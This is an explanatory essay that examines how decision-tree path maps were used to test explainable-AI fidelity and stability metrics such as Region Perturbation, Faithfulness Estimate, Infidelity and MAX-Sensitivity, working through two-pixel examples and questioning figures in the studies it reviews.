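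Some settings add more randomness by limiting each node to a random subset of the pixels. In the stability study, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tried two such settings, among others. With 16,384 pixels, these two would limit each node to 128 or 14 pixels.

The dots appear because flattening makes each pixel a separate feature and a tree tests only a limited number of features, one at a time. Flattening alone wouldn't produce them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues added linear models to a revised version of the fidelity study, and these also treat each pixel as a separate feature. But a linear model is a weighted sum of all the pixels, so its map would normally cover the whole image.

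### How little the trees had learned

Both trees predicted the labels poorly. On the validation images, their predictions differed from the correct labels by an average of 0.265 for AIXI-Shape and 0.256 for TXUXIv3 (mean absolute error). The mean squared errors were 0.107 and 0.100.

These numbers are worse than they look. A program that ignored the image and always answered with the average label would have a mean squared error equal to the variance of the labels. Each sine term lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't be more than 0.25. If the numbers of circles, squares and crosses vary independently, the variance of the label is at most

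0.25 × (½² + ¼² + ⅙²) ≈ 0.085

Both trees did worse than that. With the rescaled weights, the limit rises to about 0.10, which is roughly equal to the trees' errors. But the limit is an extreme case. If an image is equally likely to have zero, one or two of each shape and the formula uses halved counts, the variance is only 0.06. So it seems very likely that both trees predicted new images less accurately than a program that doesn't use the images at all.

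Memorisation would explain this. A tree that splits until every leaf is pure reproduces the training labels exactly. A new image then gets the label of whichever training images happened to match it on a few scattered pixels. If that label were unrelated to the correct one, the expected squared error would be twice the variance, or 0.12 in the example. The trees' errors are closer to 0.12 than to the variance of 0.06.

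Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that none of this matters for their purpose, because a good explanation method has to be faithful to bad models as well as good ones, and the path accurately records the tree's calculation even when the answer is wrong. This seems right, within limits. The classifier that used snow to identify wolves was a bad model, but a correct map of its decision would highlight the snow.

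The collections come with correct maps, which *A novel approach* builds from the positions of the shapes and the weights in the formula, but those maps would be wrong for these trees. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish correct explanations of how the data came about from correct explanations of what the model did, including any mistaken or accidental patterns it relied on. For an image with one large circle, the map of how the data came about is circle-shaped, while the map of what the tree did is a set of dots. Some of those dots may lie on empty background, because the tree also tests pixels that turn out to be dark.

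But accuracy could still affect the results of a test that uses the tree. In the stability study, the same team says the model's performance could, hypothetically, influence the metrics. This is consistent with the path being a perfect record, because a metric's score depends on how the model reacts to altered images. If a tree has memorised its training data, changing one pixel on the path can send the image to a leaf with an unrelated label. A model that had learned to count shapes would presumably react much less to a single pixel.

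### Do trees detect global patterns?

The team's own explanation for the scattered dots is that convolutional networks detect local patterns whereas decision trees detect global ones, so a tree's map marks pixels all over the image instead of compact structures. The stability study repeats this explanation and describes trees as favouring relationships across the entire image.

A path combines the answers of all its tests, so it can combine pixels in opposite corners of the image, which a single convolutional filter can't do because it covers only a small window. But the scoring of tests doesn't favour distant pixels, because the training program isn't given any information about how far apart pixels are. As the shuffling example shows, it would grow the same tree if all the distances were different.

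The two-pixel tree is a counterexample because its definition doesn't specify where A and B are. The same tree gives a map with two distant dots if they are in opposite corners, or one compact spot if they are side by side. Similarly, if a tree were trained to detect whether there is anything in the top left corner of an image, most of the dots on its map would be in that corner.

The redundancy of neighbouring pixels explains the scatter better. Once a tree has tested a pixel, the one next to it adds almost no information, so the next useful test is probably somewhere else. The ssin label also contributes, since shapes can appear anywhere and every region is about equally informative. Random choices near the bottom of the tree spread the dots further.

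The poor fit also counts against the "global patterns" account. A tree that had learned a real relationship across the whole image should be able to apply it to new images, and these trees apparently could not. The word "global" fairly accurately describes where the dots are, but it doesn't explain why they are there.

### Giving the tree something other than raw pixels

A tree can test any number computed from an image, so the dots result from the choice of features. If each feature were the average brightness of a 16 by 16 patch, an image would have 64 features instead of 16,384, and each test would highlight a whole square on the map. Neighbouring patches would also be less alike than neighbouring pixels, so the choice between them would be less arbitrary. But the tree would still need different tests to detect a circle that moved to another patch. The pattern classifier from Guidotti's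 generator avoids this by checking every position in the image, and its correct explanation is a compact block.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti take a related approach to the explanation itself. They treat an image as a set of meaningful parts, such as the wings of a bird, and measure the importance of a part by removing all of it:

importance of a part = output for the full image − output with the part removed

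When both pixels of the two-pixel tree are white, removing only A or only B changes nothing, so each has an importance of 0. If A and B belong to the same part, removing that part changes the output from 1 to 0, so its importance is 1. This is more sensible than two zeros, but it doesn't show that the tree tested only A. Larger features make the map easier to read but less precise about what the model did.

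Tests on the difference between two pixels would also let a tree compare features with each other. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a tree that has to separate points on either side of the line y = x. A person can simply ask whether y is larger than x. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it can only cut horizontally and vertically, and has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. For points spread evenly over a square, a staircase with 25 steps takes 49 tests and still gets 1% of the points wrong. Sheh and Monteath say that the tree has "shattered" a simple concept into rules that are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

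The same thing happens in images when x and y are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels. Checking whether one pixel is brighter than the one beside it is a basic test for an edge, and the result stays the same if the whole picture gets lighter. A tree needs a staircase of tests to make this comparison with raw pixels, but only one test with pixel differences. An image of this size has 32,512 pairs of pixels that touch side by side or one above the other, so the list of features would be only about twice as long. The advantage would be greatest for textured images. In AIXI-Shape, pixels have just two values, so two ordinary tests can establish that one pixel is bright and its neighbour is dark. Each difference test would also mark two pixels on the map, and someone would have to decide how to divide the weight between them.

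LIME's super-pixels are harder to use as tree features. A tree trained on 50,000 images needs the same features for all of them, but super-pixel borders follow the content of each image, so patch 7 in one image doesn't correspond to patch 7 in another. One could fit a tree to many altered copies of a single image, using tests such as "is patch 7 visible?", but that tree would only imitate another model's behaviour around that image. Its path would correctly explain the imitation but wouldn't provide the known answer that a test needs.

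### Transparent or only traceable

For the stability study, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained another tree on TXUXIv3, this time after searching for good settings. It has 64,337 nodes and a stated maximum depth of 3,064. Since every test has two outcomes, the tree has 32,168 tests and 32,169 leaves. A balanced tree with that many leaves would need a depth of only 15. The deepest limit they tried in the search was 300, so the tree must have grown without a limit.

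This tree had a mean absolute error of 0.033 and a mean squared error of 0.002, which the study calls almost perfect. The earlier tree's errors on the same collection were 0.256 and 0.100, and the improvement is hard to explain. The new tree has about one and a half training images per leaf (50,000 images and 32,169 leaves), so it can hardly have learned a compact rule for counting shapes. Better settings alone don't seem enough to turn a tree that did no better than guessing the average into one that is nearly always right. Overlap between the training and validation images or a change in how the team calculated the labels could produce such a result, but the study does not discuss the improvement.

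The tree's depth is also puzzling, because a path with 3,064 tests could mark up to 19% of the pixels in the image, but the study describes maps with very few important pixels. Perhaps most paths are much shorter than the longest one.

A person is supposed to be able to read a transparent model's steps directly. At one test per second, the longest path would take 51 minutes to read and the whole tree about nine hours. Each test would be something like "the pixel in row 41, column 17 is brighter than 0.38". Nobody could tell from such a list that the tree was supposed to count circles, or judge whether it was doing so sensibly.

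Sheh and Monteath warn against calling a model explainable just because one can trace a path from its input to its decision. They point out that any program on an ordinary computer is traceable in this sense, because one could print the contents of its memory at every step. One could also print a neural network's weights and activations. A tree is normally better because its steps mean something to a person, such as checking a patient's age and then their blood pressure. A tree that checks a long list of single pixels has mostly lost that advantage.

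They also distinguish explanations of which features a model used from explanations of how it used them. A path provides both, because it includes the thresholds and the outcome of each test. Turning it into a saliency map discards the second kind. In the two-pixel example, the map gives A a share of 0.2 but doesn't show that A was black, or that the image went on to the test of B because A was black.

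Traceability may be enough for testing a fidelity metric. The test needs an exact list of the pixels the tree read, and a computer can extract that list from a path of any length. It can't do the same for a neural network, because even a printout of every activation doesn't show how much each pixel mattered. But if no one can read the tree's path, everyone has to trust the program that turns it into a map.

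The published formula for the weights shows how an error could go unnoticed. The stability study's notation assigns each change in impurity to the node after the change, not to the node whose test caused it. Applied literally to the two-pixel tree with A black and B white, this would give A nothing and B 0.125, and the remaining 0.5 would go to a leaf, which tests no pixel. The text beside the formula describes impurity before and after a node's split, which gives the weights of 0.125 and 0.5 calculated above, so the mistake is probably only in the notation. If the same mistake were in the program, it would be easy to spot in a tree with two pixels. In a 128 by 128 image, it would produce another set of scattered dots that looked as plausible as the correct one.

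## Four fidelity metrics tested on decision-tree explanations

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built their path maps to test fidelity metrics. They ran four popular metrics on the correct maps for 2,000 validation images from each collection. None of the metrics gave a perfect average score, and they concluded that current fidelity metrics are too unreliable for real use. That conclusion assumes that a correct map should get a perfect score, which is mostly untrue of these four formulas.

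Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published the study in the journal *Information Processing & Management* in 2025. The figures below come from the January 2024 preprint.

### What the four metrics calculate

All four metrics replace some pixels, run the model again, and compare the change in output with the map. The team used the versions in Quantus, a toolbox for grading explanations. They left out several metrics that closely resemble these four, such as Pixel Flipping, which is Region Perturbation with single pixels. In the formulas below, aᵢ is the map's value for pixel i and f(x) is the model's output for image x.

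Region Perturbation comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), by Samek and colleagues. It replaces square regions one after another, starting with the most important according to the map, and never restores them. If xₖ is the image after k replacements, the drop in output so far is dₖ = f(x) − f(xₖ), and the score after L steps is

score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_L) / (L + 1)

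The divisor is L + 1 because the formula also counts the unaltered image, whose drop is zero. A good map puts the important regions first, so the output falls early and the average drop is large. The map affects the score only by setting the order of the regions, as the formal version in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows. By default, Quantus blacks out 100 regions of 8 by 8 pixels, or 39% of a 128 by 128 image.

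Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the Faithfulness Estimate in 2018. It replaces one pixel, notes the change, restores the pixel and moves on to the next. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write it as a Pearson correlation:

score = correlation, over all pixels i, between aᵢ and f(x) − f(x with pixel i replaced)

The correlation is 1 if the two lists lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

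Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed faithfulness as one of three criteria for an explanation, along with low sensitivity and low complexity. Their metric, Faithfulness Correlation, replaces random sets of pixels instead of single ones:

score = correlation, over random sets S, between the sum of aᵢ in S and f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

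An example in Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* uses 100 sets of 224 pixels each and replaces them with black.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures an error instead of a correlation. Let I be the list of amounts subtracted from the pixels. The software library InterpretDL gives the formula as

infidelity = average of [ (I₁a₁ + … + Iₙaₙ) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

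The first bracket is the drop in output that the map predicts, and the second is the actual drop. The best score is 0, and there is no upper limit.

### The scores for correct maps

The table gives the average score for each metric, with the standard deviation across images in brackets.

| Metric | Best score according to the study | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 (0.181) | 0.233 (0.163) |
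| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 (0.296) | 0.298 (0.340) |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 (0.289) | 0.487 (0.353) |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 (23.6) | 86.3 million (11 billion) |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw two conclusions from the results on black backgrounds. First, the metrics disagree about the same maps. Region Perturbation indicates very low fidelity, while the two correlations indicate much higher fidelity. Second, scores vary widely between images, even though every map is equally correct. Infidelity, for example, ranged from 0 to 481.

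Three of the four metrics did significantly worse on textured backgrounds, with larger spreads. Region Perturbation rose slightly and its spread shrank, although the paper says all four metrics got significantly worse and had larger spreads. The abstract also doesn't match the table. It gives the best metric's deviation from the expected value as 30%, but the best score in the table is 21% short of 1 on black backgrounds and 51% short on textured ones.

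The Infidelity figures for textured backgrounds can't all be right either. The lowest score was 3.09, the highest was 47.8 billion, and the average was 86.3 million. The standard deviation can therefore be at most about 2 billion, but the table lists 11 billion. A value of 1.1 billion would fit, so perhaps an exponent is wrong. Even then, the highest-scoring image alone would account for more than a quarter of the average.

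It is also unclear whether higher or lower Region Perturbation scores are better. The study treats 1 as perfect, which fits a formula that averages drops in output. But the current Quantus documentation lists lower scores as better, which would fit a program that reports the output remaining after each step. If the team's version also reported remaining output, a score of 0.219 would be fairly good.

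### Why a correct map can get an imperfect score

The team counts any shortfall from a perfect score as an error of the metric. The two-pixel tree shows that this isn't valid, because the formulas don't always give their best score to a model's correct map. The scores in this part follow from the tree's definition by simple arithmetic.

When A is black and B is white, the output is 1, and the correct map gives A a weight of 0.2, B a weight of 0.8 and the other fourteen pixels a weight of 0. For the Faithfulness Estimate, we black out each pixel in turn. Blacking out B lowers the output by 1, to 0. Blacking out A changes nothing because A is already black, and the other fourteen pixels don't affect the output. The correlation between the weights and the drops in output is 0.97.

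Faithfulness Correlation gives the same 0.97 if it uses every possible set of a given size, whether 2 pixels or 10. The score falls short of 1 only because of pixel A. The tree tested A, but A is already black, so blacking it out doesn't change the tree's output.

For Region Perturbation, each region is one pixel. We remove B first, which drops the output from 1 to 0, and then A, which leaves it at 0. The score is (1 + 1)/3, or 2/3, the highest possible in two steps. Removing all sixteen pixels in the best order would give 16/17. If the leaf's output were 0.5 instead of 1, all these scores would be half as large.

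The same limit applies to the study's trees because they output labels from the training images. These labels are never negative, so an image's score can't be higher than its original output. If each image is equally likely to contain zero, one or two of each shape, the average label is about 0.31 with raw counts in the label formula, or 0.52 with halved counts. If the trees' outputs have a similar average, even a perfect ordering could not score much above that average, and 0.219 would be somewhere between 40% and 70% of the maximum.

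A correct map can also score 0. When A and B are both white, the path contains only A, so Region Perturbation blacks out A first, which leaves the output at 1. All the other pixels, including B, are tied at a weight of zero, so the score after two steps is 0 unless B happens to come second.

The study's trees probably have this problem on a larger scale. Once a replacement sends the image down a different branch, the output depends on pixels that the original path never tested, and the map gives no information about them. A path with 16 tests uses pixels from at most 16 regions, so if Quantus blacks out 100 regions, the order of the other 84 or more is arbitrary.

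The direction of the change in output also affects the scores. Suppose we swap the labels, so the tree outputs 0 if either pixel is white and 1 if both are black. Swapping the labels doesn't change Gini impurity, so the correct map for A = 0 and B = 1 stays the same. But blacking out B now raises the output from 0 to 1, so the Faithfulness Estimate becomes −0.97 and Region Perturbation becomes −2/3. With a classifier, researchers usually watch the score of the predicted class, which tends to fall when they remove evidence for it. A regression tree has no predicted class, and covering a pixel may raise its output as easily as lower it.

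Infidelity has a different problem, because sometimes no map can reach 0. When A and B are both white, removing either one alone changes nothing, while removing both lowers the output by 1. To predict all three changes, a map would need weights of 0 for A and 0 for B that add up to 1, which is impossible. Weights of one third each give the lowest possible infidelity, 0.11 averaged over the three removals. The correct map, with all its weight on A, gets 0.33.

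The original Region Perturbation paper also removes regions in the reverse order, least important first, and measures the gap between the two output curves. It describes this gap as an indicator of the quality of the map, the model's scoring function and the replacement procedure together, so a score below 1 could come from any of the three.

### Whether wrong maps score lower

In practice, researchers use these metrics mostly to compare explainers, so a correct map doesn't need to score 1 as long as wrong maps score less. The study didn't test any wrong maps. The two-pixel tree can give a rough idea of what such a test would find. For A = 0 and B = 1, with brightness from 0 to 1:

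| Map | Faithfulness Estimate | Region Perturbation, two steps | Infidelity, removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: A 0.2, B 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Swapped: A 0.8, B 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Only B: B 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

All three metrics rank the correct map above the swapped one, a useful ability that a test can't detect if it only looks at the distance from a perfect score. But the third map scores as well as the correct map or better, even though it leaves out A, which the tree tested. The metrics measure how well a map shows which pixels change the output when they turn black, while the path shows which pixels the tree read. A gap between the two is not necessarily a defect in the metric, and which one is the true explanation is a separate dispute.

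### The replacement value and the brightness scale

A baseline value, the value that replaces a pixel, can only reveal some of a tree's tests. If a pixel was already below a test's threshold, turning it black can't change the answer, and if it was above, turning it white can't. The effect on the Faithfulness Estimate is large. These are its scores for the correct maps of all four combinations:

| A | B | Replace with black | Replace with white |
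|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | −0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 | undefined |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |
| 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined |

"Undefined" means that no single replacement changes the output, so the map has nothing to correlate with. The average over a set of images depends on whether the program skips such cases or gives them a number. Only one of the eight entries is a perfect score, although the map is correct in every case.

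Sampling adds noise to Faithfulness Correlation. With the tutorial's settings on a 128 by 128 image, each random set covers 1.4% of the pixels. If a path tests 16 pixels, about 80 of the 100 sets would miss all of them, so the output for those sets could not change. The score would depend on the other 20 or so sets, most of which would contain just one pixel from the path. Repeating the calculation with new sets could give a noticeably different score for the same map and tree.

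Infidelity also depends on the units of brightness. When we remove B from the image with A = 0 and B = 1, the map predicts a drop of 0.8 and the actual drop is 1, so infidelity is 0.2² = 0.04. If the program stores white as 255 instead of 1, and we adjust the tree's thresholds to match, the tree behaves the same and the actual drop is still 1. But the amount removed from B is now 255, so the map predicts a drop of 255 × 0.8 = 204, and infidelity is 203² = 41,209.

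Changing the attribution's units has the same effect. By default, Quantus does not rescale the map before calculating infidelity. The *Metrics* documentation for Captum, another toolbox, describes a setting that makes the score independent of the map's scale, but it is also off by default. With that setting, the scores of 0.04 and 41,209 above would both become 0.

The brightness scale of the images would hardly be enough to explain the huge Infidelity scores on textured backgrounds, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't report it. The highest score, 47.8 billion, is the square of about 219,000. Even at a brightness of 255, one replacement would have to remove a total map weight of about 857 to produce that score, and each test on a path adds less than 1. The default Quantus patch for this metric is 4 by 4 pixels, so the tree would have had to test the same few pixels hundreds of times. The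 cause remains unclear, and the score is very weak evidence of whether Infidelity can recognise a correct map.

### Do unfamiliar images explain the results?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the poor results to out-of-distribution inputs, images unlike those the model was trained on. They had expected worse scores on textures, where black patches stand out, and took the results as confirmation.

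They also raise a practical concern about classifiers with a catch-all class for images that fit no other class. Covering parts of an image already in that class will normally leave it there, so the output doesn't change and the metric has nothing to measure. They consider this a serious problem in medicine, where many tasks have only two classes. The two-pixel tree has the same problem when A and B are both black, because the output is already 0 and blacking out pixels can't change it.

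Neural networks often handle unfamiliar images poorly. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), who test explanations on satellite and aerial images, give an example in which a network was 90% confident that a picture showed agricultural land. When they covered part of that land with a black rectangle, the confidence rose to 99%. With most of the picture covered, it was still 38%. Under a fidelity metric, the part covered first would count as evidence against the label "agricultural land", though the rectangle itself may have caused the rise.

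A decision tree reacts differently because it tests single pixels and can't respond to how strange an image looks as a whole. Every leaf also holds at least one training image, so the output is always a value that occurred in training. But an altered image can still produce a rare combination of test results. Neighbouring pixels nearly always match in the training images, so if a metric blacks out just one of a pair, the tree may take a branch that only a few training images took, where the label is close to arbitrary.

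This can also happen on black backgrounds, because a black pixel in the middle of a white square is a hole, and none of the training squares has one. The two collections therefore differ less than they seem to.

The comparison also changes the tree as well as the background, because the team trained a separate tree on each collection. The trees may differ in depth, thresholds and the number of training images that reached each leaf, and any of these differences could weaken the correlation between impurity weights and changes in output. A better test would keep the tree trained on the textured collection and vary the replacement value, for instance by filling a covered region with the same region from another training image. If the scores recovered, unfamiliar images would be a good explanation for the poor scores.

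The result for Region Perturbation is inconclusive. Its score hardly changed, even though it covers more of the image by default than the other metrics and one might therefore expect textures to affect it most. However, odd images can also raise the score of a metric that treats larger drops in the model's output as better, since the output may fall simply because the image is unfamiliar to the model.

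### Checks that need no correct map

The earlier meta-evaluations check metrics against stated conditions, so they don't need a correct map. Tomsett and colleagues took their conditions from psychological testing. They point out that testing validity, meaning whether a metric measures fidelity at all, would require the true saliency maps. Without these, they tested reliability, meaning whether a metric gives consistent results. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing.

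They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They then made maps with four explainers and, for comparison, an edge detector. For each of 10,000 test images, they scored the maps with Region Perturbation on single pixels and with the Faithfulness Estimate on 100 randomly chosen pixels. They replaced pixels with either the collection's average colour or random colours.

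Their three checks were:

- whether a metric ranks the explainers in the same order from one image to the next
- whether the scores of different explainers rise and fall together across images
- whether different metrics agree about the same maps.

For the ranking check they used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for Region Perturbation with 100 steps and average-colour replacement. With random colours it fell to 0.22. The Faithfulness Estimate never got above 0.18.

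The metrics also disagreed. On SHAP maps, the rank correlation between the Faithfulness Estimate and Region Perturbation was 0.00, and the highest figure for any explainer was 0.34. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the order of the explainers reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. They suggest this happened because an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little that the network needs. The edge detector doesn't use the model, so a metric that ranks it among the best is measuring something other than fidelity, at least in this setting.

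The ranking check is less convincing because it assumes that the same explainer is usually better for every image. SHAP might be more accurate than plain gradients on one photograph and less accurate on the next, in which case even a perfect metric would rank them inconsistently. Tomsett and colleagues make a similar allowance for differences in the scores themselves, since some images may be harder to explain than others.

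In Tomsett and colleagues' results, the average Faithfulness Estimate was close to zero for every explainer on the photographs, compared with 0.775 for correct maps of the tree on black backgrounds. The explainers may have been poor, but the tree is also an unusually easy case for this metric because its output can depend on one pixel. A convolutional network combines many pixels, so changing any one of them usually has little effect. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues tried to produce true maps from images generated by simple rules. This required very simple models, and they report that the results did not indicate what they later found with more complex ones.

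Hedström and colleagues turned conditions of this sort into scores with MetaQuantus, a program that tests metrics under small and disruptive changes. A good metric should give nearly the same result after a small change and a clearly different one after a disruptive change. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the program tested ten fidelity metrics, and Pixel Flipping did best, though not perfectly. This result is hard to reconcile with the other two evaluations. Tomsett and colleagues found essentially the same procedure unreliable. The tree study didn't test Pixel Flipping separately because it describes the metric as too similar to Region Perturbation, which got the lowest of the three scores out of 1 on black backgrounds. The tree's output limits this score, which may explain some of the conflict.

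Klotz and colleagues used MetaQuantus to test ten metrics of several kinds on three datasets of satellite and aerial images. They found that fidelity metrics share the weaknesses of explainers that cover pixels, such as LIME, because both depend on the value that replaces the covered pixels. Metrics for other properties, such as whether a map stays similar when the image changes slightly, were more stable.

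Researchers can check conditions like these on the neural networks they care about, but the conditions can't expose a metric that is consistently biased. In the two-pixel example, the Faithfulness Estimate drops sharply when we swap the weights of A and B, as it should, and it would give the same result every time. But it still gives a better score to the map that leaves out A. Only a comparison with the path reveals this, and it is an error only if we accept the path as the truth.

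### Changing the model instead of the metric

One way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a network on them. An earlier method of this kind, ROAR, removes the pixels that an explainer marks as important from all the training images and trains a new network on the result. If accuracy falls a lot, the explainer found pixels that mattered. But the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. If the explainer's maps led ROAR to cut a round hole in every picture of a circle, the new network could recognise circles by the hole. ROAR also needs a new network for each explainer.

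Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid both problems by training the existing network a little further on images with randomly chosen parts missing. No explainer influences the choice, so the gaps reveal nothing about the class, and one adapted network can serve for all explainers. The test then removes a random sample of the most important pixels and measures how much accuracy falls:

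score = accuracy on the original images − accuracy after random removal from the top s pixels

A cap keeps the test from removing a larger share of the image than was ever missing in training. Suppose the network was trained on images with up to 10% of their pixels missing, and the test should remove half of the top 8,192 pixels of a 128 by 128 image. That would be 4,096 pixels, but the cap is 1,638, or 10% of the image, so the test removes only a fifth of the top group.

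To check their metric on maps of known quality, Zheng and colleagues took maps from an existing explainer and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise, assuming that more noise makes a map worse. A good metric should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlations when the test removes important pixels, combined over removal sizes from 5% to 95%. The comparison is set up so that −1 is a perfect ranking and 1 is exactly backwards. "Plain removal" deletes all the marked pixels from the original network's input, and R-Fidelity deletes a random sample of them without extra training.

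| Images and original maps | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Plain removal ranked the Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100 almost backwards, so it generally scored noise above the original map. This is stronger evidence against removal-based metrics than the tree study provides, because here they put worse maps above better ones, while the tree study only shows them falling short of a perfect score. F-Fidelity did best or equal best in every row, though −0.60 is far from perfect. R-Fidelity did just as well in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer pixels, and the extra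 training made a difference only in the hardest case.

The order of removal mattered even more. When the test kept the important pixels and removed others, all four methods ranked the image maps perfectly on the combined measure. Their scores differed more on Boiler, a collection of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults, where plain removal scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36, R-Fidelity 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86 (1 is a perfect ranking).

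A known ranking is a weaker test of a metric than a known explanation. The ranking holds only if the original map is reasonably faithful, because adding noise to a map that was already wrong wouldn't reliably make it worse. A metric could also rank all six versions correctly while scoring them all too high. The noisy maps do provide a set of wrong answers, and the tree study could easily have added its own by shuffling the weights on each path.

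F-Fidelity would be awkward to test on a decision tree. A researcher can't keep training a standard tree as they can a network, so they would have to grow a new one from images with missing pixels. The new tree would probably test different pixels, because a pixel that is often missing predicts the label less reliably. Its paths would then differ from the original tree's, and the maps taken from the original would no longer be the known answer for the model under test. R-Fidelity leaves the model unchanged, so a version of it that measures changes in a numerical output could go through the same test as the other four metrics.

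## Two stability metrics tested on decision-tree explanations

Researchers usually want explanations to be stable as well as faithful. Stability, which some authors call robustness, means that similar inputs get similar explanations. If a little noise in a breast scan moves the bright patch on the saliency map from one corner to another, a doctor has reason to distrust both maps. In December 2024, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested two stability metrics with a decision tree, and this time they included random noise, which should get a bad score. Both metrics gave it a low score, which means nearly perfect stability. The team concluded that the metrics are unreliable, but the low scores probably come from how the software scales them.

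### How the two metrics work

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined MAX-Sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. AVG-Sensitivity uses the average change instead. If e(x) is the map for image x, and y is an altered image within a distance r of x, then

MAX-Sensitivity = largest value of ‖e(y) − e(x)‖

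AVG-Sensitivity = average value of ‖e(y) − e(x)‖

The double bars stand for the size of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The best score is 0, which means the map doesn't change, and there is no upper limit.

A program can't try every nearby image, so it makes noisy copies, computes a new map for each, and takes the largest or average change in the map. By default, Quantus makes 200 copies and changes each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.2. Captum makes 10 copies and changes pixels by up to 0.02.

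The two-pixel tree shows how the metrics differ. Suppose B is white, A is dark grey with a brightness of 0.31, and both thresholds are 0.5. The tree tests A and then B, with impurity weights of 0.125 and 0.5. If noise lifts A above 0.5, the path ends after the first test, so A's weight becomes 0.375 and B's becomes 0. The distance between the maps before and after the noise is √(0.25² + 0.5²), or 0.56.

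With noise of up to 0.2, this happens in 2.5% of copies, so MAX-Sensitivity is 0.56 but AVG-Sensitivity is only 0.014. A program that makes 10 copies would miss the change 78% of the time and report a MAX-Sensitivity of 0, while one that makes 200 would miss it less than 1% of the time. *FRInGe* (2026) accordingly describes its sampled maximum as an approximation rather than a worst-case bound.

Both metrics are still in use. *DocXEval* (2026) applies them to models that process documents, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports both because a good average can hide a single large change.

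### Two tests with opposite expected results

In the Perfect Explanation Test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the metrics to the path maps of the large tree they had trained on textured images. They reasoned that a correct explanation should be perfectly stable, so they expected scores of 0. Both metrics gave 0.000, with no variation between images.

In the Random Output Test, the team replaced the maps with noise, drawing each pixel's value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also replaced the predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. An explanation like this has no stability, so they expected scores of 1. Instead, MAX-Sensitivity was 0.011 and AVG-Sensitivity was 0.010, each with a standard deviation of 0.003.

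The second test is a negative control, meaning a good score on it would reveal a fault in the metric. Without it, a metric that returned 0 for everything would pass.

Stability metrics especially need checking because an explainer can get a perfect score without using the model. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation gets the best possible MAX-Sensitivity score. For example, an explainer that always marked the centre pixel would score a perfect 0 on any model.

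MetaQuantus, the program that tests metrics without a known explanation, also has a negative check. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) disrupted either the image or the network's weights and counted how often the score got worse. For MAX-Sensitivity on a large collection of photographs, it got worse in 45% of comparisons in one version of the check and only 2% in the other. These poor results may not reflect a fault in the metric, since a badly disrupted network can have very steady maps. Using random noise as the explanation removes this doubt about what the metric should find.

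### Why the tree's maps scored zero

A path map does not change until a pixel crosses one of the thresholds on the path, so very small noise gives a score of 0 almost automatically.

Suppose the program stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A tree normally puts its threshold halfway between two brightness levels in the training images, for example at 96.5 if the levels are 96 and 97. With noise of up to 0.2, a pixel at 96 can't exceed 96.2, so the test has the same result in every copy. In rare cases, the result can change. If the two levels are 96 and 98, the threshold is 97, and noise could move a pixel of exactly 97 in a new image to either side of it.

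The same noise has a much larger effect if brightness runs from 0 to 1, because 0.2 is then a fifth of the range. If brightness levels and thresholds are evenly spread, the noise would reverse about 9% of the tests, and a path with 16 tests would change in roughly four out of five copies.

Researchers therefore have to match the noise to the brightness scale. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) rescales its images to the range −1 to 1 and lowers the noise setting in Quantus to 0.02. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report neither the brightness scale nor the size of the noise, so readers can't tell from their paper how demanding the first test was.

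### A correct map can change abruptly

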